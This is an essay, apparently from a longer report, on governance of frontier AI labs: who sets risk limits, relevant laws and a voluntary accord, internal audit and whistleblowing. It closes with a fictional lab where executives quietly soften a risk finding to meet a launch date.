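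To go further, a company has to give up part of the decision, or a government has to take it. Outsiders can set the limit, do the measurement, or check that the company followed its rules, and they can take over any one of these jobs without the others. In the earlier hacking example, a regulator could set the 20% limit, an outside laboratory could run the 100 tasks, and an auditor could confirm that nobody discarded an unfavorable run.

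A lab can let outsiders set the limit, measure against it, or check the result without handing over the other two tasks. Suppose the lab sets its own limit at 60%. It honestly reports a score of 15%, the auditor confirms that everyone followed the procedure, and neither has any reason to ask whether 60% was too high. Embedded assessors have taken over a little of the measurement at OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the new laws and voluntary schemes deal with the check, but hardly anyone outside the labs sets a limit.

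### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign the code commit to "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks" at every level of the organisation. They have to assign people to oversee the risks, manage them, support and monitor that work, and give assurance that it is adequate. These roles resemble the three lines model. The code also lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff, but only as one example of a healthy risk culture, so a company could probably sign it and still let a research leader set the pay of the people who test his models.

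The code lets companies set their own limits. Each one must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers", explain why they are appropriate, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The AI Act does let the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest these laws come to an outside veto, although the Commission is most likely to use it after a launch.

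California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. It must include the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and its internal governance practices, both of which the developer chooses. The developer must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but the law doesn't require it to use any.

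SB 53 makes a company's own limits enforceable, because a developer that violates its framework breaks the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of $1 billion for the value of a launch, so a single fine would be at most 0.1% of that. The law may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises less is less likely to violate its framework.

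New York came closer to setting a limit. Under the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025, a large developer could not have released a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, so the company would not have had the final say. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 mostly follows California's law, so developers write their own thresholds.

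Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, but an audit requirement doesn't set a risk limit by itself. Unless a state also writes a standard, auditors can only check whether a company did what it said it would do. They could still find a skipped test or an undisclosed waiver, which would otherwise probably be revealed only by a whistleblower or an investigation.

Lawmakers have set some numerical thresholds, but for computing power rather than danger. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A company whose model exceeds these thresholds has more duties, but it can still train and release the model if it meets them.

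### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary, one-page agreement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, internal controls monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. Second, an internal team makes sure those controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes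 any problems.

The last layer, the board committee, is the most useful for separation. If the auditor and the internal team report to it directly, the chief executive can't quietly soften their findings first. OpenAI already had such a committee, but adding one might be a real change at a company that lacks one.

None of the four layers includes a limit. The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a lab wants its filters to block 90% of dangerous requests and they do, the auditor can approve them without considering whether the other 10% could cause a disaster.

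The companies also keep a lot of control over the check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to avoid being the strictest one available. A company could reduce this problem by having the board committee hire the auditor for a fixed term, but the published text doesn't require this.

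The latest news on the accord is from December 3, when administration officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, so some apparently still had no auditor two months after signing. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and the board committees "will aim to" meet by then to review compliance.

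The accord could eventually lead to binding rules, since its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on October 4 Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Crowell & Moring says the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. If Congress codified the four layers as they stand, the law would require companies to check their controls but would still let them choose their own limits.

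### The standards body planned by three labs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write common standards. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working to create a body for this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

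SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Certifying auditors would help fix a weakness in the White House accord, because a company could no longer choose an auditor that nobody else considered competent. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's article, adds that SAFA would define how the labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

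SAFA's standards could therefore limit how freely a lab interprets its own thresholds. For example, SAFA could specify how many attempts a model gets at each hacking task, so a launch team could no longer choose the number that suited it. But nobody has announced that SAFA would decide how much risk is acceptable.

The labs modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms but is not a government agency. The comparison leaves out where FINRA gets its power. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The labs haven't explained what SAFA could do to a member that ignored it. Unless the law requires membership, a lab that failed a test could leave.

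Funding raises a similar problem. The companies haven't published any rules on who would pay for SAFA. If three members each paid a third of the budget, any one of them could threaten to leave and withdraw its third. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), which predates SAFA, argues that industry initiatives aren't necessarily independent when the leading developers provide nearly all the money.

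But industry can fund a body without controlling it. FINRA's members also pay for it, but they can't stop paying and stay in business. SAFA would be more independent if its members committed several years' fees in advance, set by a fixed formula, and if labs that left got no refund.

The public also doesn't know how SAFA would choose its leaders. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, to be chief executive. They also approached Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 mentions Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though the companies hadn't contacted everyone on the list.

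Both advisers would bring rare expertise but would have conflicts of interest to manage. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Barnes's organisation, METR, assesses models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so she could help write standards for auditors that METR would have to meet. The people who understand these models best have mostly worked with the labs, so SAFA would probably need strict rules on who must step aside from which decisions. If the three labs can dismiss SAFA's chief executive by a vote, she would depend on the companies she judges in much the same way as OpenAI's advisory group depends on Altman.

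All of this comes from reports in September, when SAFA was still a plan. Its designers hadn't settled who could join, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the American government.

### Who should set the limits

Current practice is very different from what experts said they wanted in 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside the network.

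| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest of all 98 statements. Participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56). They preferred accredited third parties for this verification (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They still wanted companies to contribute to the discussion (1.12), which fits the distinction between informing a limit and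 deciding it.

These results measure opinion, and a popular arrangement may not work well. Fewer than 130 people answered the questions on who should set thresholds. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, and they were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33 for everyone else). Schuett and colleagues also warn that they may have implied that thresholds are desirable by asking so much about them.

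A panel of twenty people with different interests may agree on a sentence that each of them reads differently. The job of interpreting it would then go back to the company unless the panel kept it. Some participants also doubted that members of the public know enough about the technology to contribute much.

Koessler and colleagues make the case for regulators setting risk limits. (Jonas Schuett worked on both papers, so they aren't entirely independent.) Choosing an acceptable level of risk means weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, and a company that profits from launching the model has a weak claim to make that judgment. Regulators act for the people who would bear the harm, and can consult them before setting a limit. In the nuclear, shipping, aviation and space industries, regulators already require or recommend specific limits on risk.

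British nuclear regulation sets two limits on the yearly risk of death. The upper limit is 1 in 10,000, and regulators treat a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator sets the limits, and the operator, who knows the plant, has to justify what it does between them.

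AI regulators could divide the work in the same way, although the experts in the survey were neutral about this. They would first need better estimates of risk. If estimates of a model's chance of helping cause a catastrophe can be wrong by a factor of 100, a company can defend a figure of 1 in a million when the real one is 1 in 10,000. This is partly why Koessler and colleagues recommend only that regulators explore such limits for now.

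In September 2026, more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding government oversight of the most capable models to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. They have no treaty yet, and the United States has chosen the voluntary accord.

### What outsiders know, and how fast rules age

A regulator that has never trained a large model depends on the labs to explain what the models can do. ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise or money to examine the newest models properly. The labs have an interest in raising this doubt because they are proposing to take over some of the work. But the worry is reasonable, since the labs can outbid the government for staff.

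Builders know their models best, which is a reason to let them help with the measurement but not to let them choose the limit, as with limit-setters inside a lab. A regulator could require access to records and staff, as bank supervisors do, to find out whether a particular model exceeds the limit. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug companies also know their products best, yet governments don't let them be the only judges of safety.

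Governments can also give in to pressure. The White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but according to 李, the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The administration then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. If a chief executive can stop a regulator from being created, he may also be able to get its limits relaxed. Someone who sets limits from outside a company therefore needs the same protections as someone inside it, including a fixed term and a budget that the regulated companies can't cut.

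Legal limits can also go out of date. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 14 of the 45 participants raised this problem about limits on computing power. Suppose better methods make computing power three times as effective each year, as in Anthropic's example. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 next year. In a little over two years, a company could build an equally dangerous model without reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

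Limits stated as test scores become outdated even faster, because a model may soon complete every task on the test. A limit stated as harm to people lasts much longer, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is no more acceptable when engineers invent a new kind of reactor. A legislature could therefore set the acceptable level of harm, and a regulator could translate it into capability thresholds and review them every year or so. The regulator could make urgent changes between reviews, but only to tighten a threshold.

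This would still be slower than a lab's own process. At a conference in Singapore in October, the American national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against handing cybersecurity to slow-moving international institutions. His concern applies to emergencies, when a lab has to act within hours, but much less to choosing a limit, which should be settled long before a launch. OpenAI published its Critical threshold more than a year before warning that Astra might have reached it.

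### Meta's case against common rules

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta holds that no single body, public or private, should govern AI, and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly describes safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve and fears that regulation would slow innovation.

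A good argument for Meta's position is that if every lab follows the same wrong standard, they all make the same mistake, whereas separate limits give one of them a chance to notice. Leading companies can also write rules that suit their own products. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Meta, and SAFA would decide which models need testing. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, probably wouldn't face the first round of evaluations but might come under the standards later. Some people in the industry worry that these developers would have little say in writing the standards.

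Zuckerberg does accept some outside checks. He signed the White House accord and called it "a significant positive step". The accord suits his position because each company chooses its own controls and auditor.

But Meta's approach doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Managers can still accept far too much risk, because other people would bear most of the harm. Making each company liable for harm from its products would solve this only if the company had to pay for all the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Competition between labs doesn't protect the people harmed either, since they may never have used the product that harmed them.

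Meta's objections are strongest against a body run by its rivals and much weaker against a public regulator that sets the same outer limit for every company, consults all of them and lets each decide how to stay below it. Meta opposes such a regulator too, and its main remaining argument is that the regulator would make mistakes and slow the industry down. Both are likely, but whether they outweigh the mistakes of a company that judges its own launch depends on how much harm the model could do. That is a reason to start with the few limits that concern mass deaths and leave the rest to the labs.

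## Testing whether a separation is real

If governments leave most risk limits to the labs, the public depends on arrangements inside companies that it mostly can't see. A board member or auditor can check whether a lab's limit-setter works the way the lab's rules describe by following one past launch through the lab's records.

### Following one launch through the records

The procedure has six steps. It assumes that someone has already listed who officially controls each decision about the limit.

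1. Choose the launch. The auditor should do this, because the lab would naturally offer its best example. A good choice is a launch the company badly wanted, of a model that scored close to a limit. Nobody has much reason to interfere with an easy launch.
2. Date every step from documents. The important dates are when the company chose the launch date, when the limit-setter approved the test plan, when the first results came in and when she made her finding. Timestamps from email and file systems are better than minutes, which people sometimes write afterwards.
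3. Compare the drafts of the risk finding. For each change that made the model look safer, find out who asked for it and what new evidence they had. Corrections are normal. It is a bad sign if "exceeds the limit" became "may approach the limit" and nobody ran another test in between.
4. List the refusals, delays, waivers and overrides for at least the last ten launches, along with any amendments to the limit. Labs may call a waiver a "clarification" or a "conditional approval", so look for every model that went ahead without meeting a requirement.
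5. Interview the limit-setters without their managers, including some who have left. Ask when they last wanted to stop something, whom they told and what happened next. Ask the launch team what it changed because it expected an objection.
6. Check who decided the limit-setters' pay and reappointment. A board may formally approve a bonus that the chief executive proposed, so look for the first person who suggested a figure. Then compare each person's pay before and after their most unwelcome objection.

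Examining one launch can reveal a failure, but it can't prove that the separation works. An auditor who finds nothing wrong should repeat the procedure with a launch chosen at random.

Someone outside the company can do only part of this.

| Step | What published material allows |
|---|---|
| Choose a launch | All of it |
| Date the steps | Policy changes, announcements, safety reports and the release |
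| Compare drafts | Successive versions of a policy, but not drafts of a finding |
| List refusals, delays, waivers and overrides | Only those that the company or the press has disclosed |
| Interview limit-setters | Public statements by people who have left |
| Check pay and reappointment | The formal rules, if the company publishes them |

For example, outsiders can see that OpenAI rated Astra Critical two days before releasing it. But OpenAI hasn't published when its staff first drafted that finding or when its executives chose September 3 as the release date. Without those dates, outsiders can't tell whether the finding could still have delayed the launch.

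Anthropic publishes more that outsiders can check. It keeps a public log of policy versions and, by the summer of 2026, had posted marked-up comparisons for four of them. It promises that each Risk Report will review decisions made since the last report to use certain powerful models internally, including whether those decisions still look reasonable. Since July, it has required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version. But the public learned about the late tests of 2024 only because Anthropic reported them itself.

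### Twelve approvals in a row

Refusals are easy to count, but the count can easily be misread. As an invented example, suppose a working review sends back 20% of launches and a nominal one sends back 1%. If the launches are independent, the chance of twelve approvals in a row is 0.80^12, or 6.9%, under the working review and 0.99^12, or 88.6%, under the nominal one. Twelve straight approvals are therefore about 13 times as likely if the review is nominal.

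How much this should change a board member's mind depends on what she believed before. If she thought the two kinds of review were equally likely, she should now be about 93% confident that the lab's review is nominal. If she had thought there was only a 10% chance that it was nominal, she should now raise that to about 59%.

But a team that expects a refusal will usually wait until its model is ready. Suppose the limit-setter would refuse 20 of every 100 launches as first planned, and the teams fix 18 of those before they apply. She then refuses only 2% of launches, and the chance of twelve straight approvals is 78%. The chance under the nominal review is 89%, so the board member can learn almost nothing from the approvals.

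She therefore also needs to count launches that teams withdrew, delayed or added safeguards to because of the review. Suppose a working review changes or stops 30% of launches, and a nominal one 3%. If two of the twelve launches were changed or stopped, that result is nearly 4 times as likely under a working review as under a nominal one, since (0.30 ÷ 0.03)^2 × (0.70 ÷ 0.97)^10 is about 3.8. The ratio is the same even if the limit-setter never refused a launch.

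A lab can easily exaggerate afterwards how many changes the limit-setter caused. A change should count only if it followed a dated comment from the limit-setter and made a real difference to the risk. A launch that was delayed because chips arrived late doesn't count, and neither does a safeguard the team had already planned.

The size of the launches matters too. A limit-setter who refused three minor products a year but always approved the flagship model would have a respectable refusal rate but little control over the largest risks. Twelve small updates to one model are also closer to one decision than to twelve.

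### What internal auditors examine

Directors don't have time to follow many launches themselves. In other industries, they rely on internal auditors, the third line of the three lines model, who usually report to the board's audit committee.

Schuett (2024) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive, who leads the internal auditors, tells the board how far it can trust that report.

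At an AI lab, the auditors could start with the model tests. Schuett points out that the people who build a model often test it during training, and may play down worrying results without meaning to. The auditors could sit in on discussions of those results and challenge biased interpretations. They could also ask how the lab decides which capabilities to test, compare its choices with those of other labs, and hire outside hackers to test its security.

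Auditors would also check whether the lab follows its safety framework. A pause would cost the company a lot, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a team takes the framework seriously or only meets its formal requirements.

The practical details come mostly from *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes between audits of models, of the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance. A governance audit is the most relevant to separation because it covers release decisions, the escalation of concerns and the control of overrides. It is also the cheapest, because auditors mostly need interviews and documents, and its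 findings stay useful longer because decision rights change slowly.

A governance audit can miss bad practice when the procedures are good. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers used known vulnerabilities that it hadn't fixed. An auditor checking whether a lab's separation is real should therefore also compare a few reported test scores with the original logs.

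### Access, timing and staffing

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have access to everything they need, but they can only draw conclusions from what they see. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to decide, and written procedures show whether the rules are well designed. Auditors need interviews, incident records and internal messages to learn whether people follow those rules, and test results and system logs to check a reported score.

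If a lab withholds some of this, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions. Labs have good reason to restrict access to model weights, because a thief could do great harm with them. But an auditor doesn't need the weights to find out who softened a risk finding, so security is a poor reason to refuse her the drafts.

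Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a lab could release three models between annual audits. They suggest more frequent audits where risks change quickly, and unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks after a serious event, such as a launch without the required safety approvals.

A lab can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know the company well and can review confidential material without it leaving the lab, but outsiders may think the lab is assessing itself. Auditors recruited from a safety team could also review controls they helped design, unless they wait before auditing their old work.

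An outside firm can start quickly and has done many audits, but it knows less than in-house auditors about how the lab works. It may also hope to sell consulting services to the executives it is auditing. The British bank Monzo began with an outside firm in 2018, later used both the firm and its own staff, and had mostly in-house auditors by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the lab who can hire specialists for particular audits. This executive could look at the most sensitive material herself and give the specialists only what they need. Having outsiders do the interviews might also help when testing separation, because limit-setters may worry that an in-house auditor will one day want a job from their manager.

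### How managers can capture the auditors

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who formally answer to the board. A chief executive can suggest that other topics are more urgent when the auditors plan their year, respond slowly to requests for documents, or ask for milder wording to keep relations friendly. An auditor who hopes to move into management may choose different topics or soften their wording without being asked.

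A board can look for capture much as an auditor looks for nominal separation. It can compare the auditors' original plan with the one it approved, and their draft reports with the ones it received. It can also meet the chief audit executive without other executives present. Schuett recommends using outside auditors and testers as well, because even a well-designed internal function may lose its independence.

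Internal audit has other drawbacks. It can delay a launch by weeks or months if auditors find a flaw serious enough that the lab has to repeat its tests, although Schuett thinks such delays may be in the company's own interest. It is also hard to staff, because few people have experience in both AI and auditing.

Studies in other industries have linked internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But companies that were already careful may have been more willing to pay for good auditors, and the studies of bank risk officers have a similar limitation.

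### Which labs have internal auditors

Schuett found no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and warned that a lab might use another name for it. By December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking a lab's governance as a whole or its compliance with its safety framework.

Anthropic has since come closer by promising regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, in addition to a roughly annual outside check of its procedures. But the policy doesn't specify who does the internal review or require that person to report to the board. If the Responsible Scaling Officer runs it, they will be checking their own work.

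OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar problem. The Safety Advisory Group is responsible for overseeing whether the company follows the framework, and also carries out many of the framework's steps. This supervision is useful, but an internal auditor would need to examine the group as well.

Google DeepMind's parent is a listed company, and listed companies normally have internal auditors. Those auditors may cover some of DeepMind's work, though outsiders can't tell how much. Six companies promised under the White House accord to form internal teams, which could also become audit functions if they report to the board and take no part in the work they check.

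### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Even good auditors will miss things that an engineer sees every day. The engineer needs to be able to tell someone other than the person whose decision she is questioning.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves launches and handles reports of policy breaches, so a complaint about a launch may well be a complaint about the officer's own decision.

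According to AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy let staff report anonymously through an outside company's software and sent reports about the officer to Anthropic's president. The July 2026 policy sends such reports to at least one board member, which is better because the president is another executive. But it doesn't specify who investigates or require the officer to stay out of the investigation.

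The rule also depends on someone recognising that a report concerns the officer. Suppose an engineer reports that a team gave a model one attempt at each task when the plan required ten. If the officer quietly approved the change, the engineer may not know that her report concerns the officer. She can send it to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, but she has no particular reason to. It would be safer to keep the officer out of any investigation into a launch that the officer approved.

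Between quarterly updates, the policy requires Anthropic to tell the board about a report only if it turns out to be correct and involves a material safety risk. The investigator therefore has a lot of influence over whether directors learn of a problem before a launch or up to three months later.

Some complaints may not count as breaches. The officer has the power to interpret the policy, so an employee who thinks the officer read a threshold too generously may be reporting a bad judgement rather than a broken rule.

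In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the complete Risk Report. At least 200 employees must now receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information has become too sensitive to share so widely, which is plausible for a growing company, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

### OpenAI's policy and the law

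OpenAI handles complaints about its Preparedness Framework under its general misconduct policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The policy covers violations of law or company policy and anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society, so an employee could use it to report a dangerous launch that broke no rule. It allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith.

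OpenAI employees have been able to raise concerns anonymously by phone or online, through the Integrity Line, since April 2024. The company also recognises their right to go to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly assessing OpenAI's response to its own advice. Other companies had published less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI answered that its policy was private and applied only to its employees, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer.

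Employees have some legal protection whatever their company's policy is. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that American federal rules already forbid retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, and that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 add protections specific to AI.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company hasn't broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. A product engineer might not be covered, though California has a more general law for employees who report illegal conduct.

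Contracts can still discourage people from speaking. According to AIWI, when OpenAI dropped its exit terms in 2024, it did not release former employees from promises not to criticise the company if it had made the same promise to them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements violated federal protections. Anthropic's policy now rules out terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

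An auditor can test a reporting channel by checking how long each investigation took, who ran it, and whether people who gave their names were still employed a year later and paid as well as similar colleagues. An absence of reports is as hard to interpret as an absence of refusals, because the lab may have no problems or its staff may not trust the channel. Such distrust is a concern at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers in October.

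### A fictional lab that passes on paper

Merrow is an invented AI lab with excellent rules. Its board appoints the head of a separate Risk Office. She can block any launch, and only the board can overrule her. A board committee approves her pay. Merrow has an internal auditor and an anonymous reporting line, and it has never granted a waiver. The Risk Office has approved all of the last twelve launches.

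A new director asks an outside auditor to test the arrangement. The auditor chooses Merrow's most profitable launch, a coding model, and records the date of each step. Merrow's limit for this kind of model is a score of 20% on a set of hacking tasks.

| Date | Document | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | Customer contract | Merrow promises delivery on March 3 |
| February 2 | Test plan | Risk Office requires ten attempts at each task |
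| February 20 | First draft of the finding | Model scores 31%, over the limit |
| February 23 | Calendar entry | Head of product meets the head of the Risk Office |
| February 24 | Amended test plan | "Clarification" reduces ten attempts to one |
| February 26 | Final finding | Model scores 14%, under the limit |
| March 3 | Announcement | Merrow releases the model on time |

Between the two findings, staff ran no new test and only recounted the same results, using just the first attempt at each task. Merrow recorded this as a clarification, but it was in effect a waiver. The head of product may have had a reasonable argument for the change, because some attackers do get only one chance. But he made it after seeing the score, and the Risk Office accepted it without asking anyone who knew how real attackers behave.

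Merrow replies that the Risk Office has changed other launches, and gives two examples. The auditor finds that a chip shortage had delayed one of them, and that in the other, the team had designed the new safeguard a month before the Risk Office saw the model. The auditor therefore has twelve approvals and no sign that the review ever changed anything.

She then interviews the Risk Office's five employees without their manager. Three of them thought the final finding was wrong. One had used the anonymous line to report the change. Her complaint went to the chief operating officer, who manages the head of product, and he closed it in two days.

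The pay records explain why the head of the Risk Office gave in. The board committee approves her bonus, but it has always accepted the chief executive's figure. The previous year, after she held up a launch for six days, he cut her bonus by 40% for "poor cooperation with partners". The committee approved the cut without asking what the phrase meant.

Merrow's internal auditor could have found all this. He had put launch decisions on his plan for the year, but the chief executive persuaded him to look at travel expenses first, and the board saw only the revised plan.

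The auditor concludes that the separation was nominal for this launch and recommends checking a second launch before judging the other eleven. The board can repair some of the damage immediately by setting the bonus itself and sending launch reports to a director. It also has to decide whether to restrict a model that has already been on sale for months.

An outsider would have seen none of this. Merrow's published safety report gives a score of 14% against a limit of 20%. Under its rules, only the board can overrule the Risk Office, and nobody overruled it.
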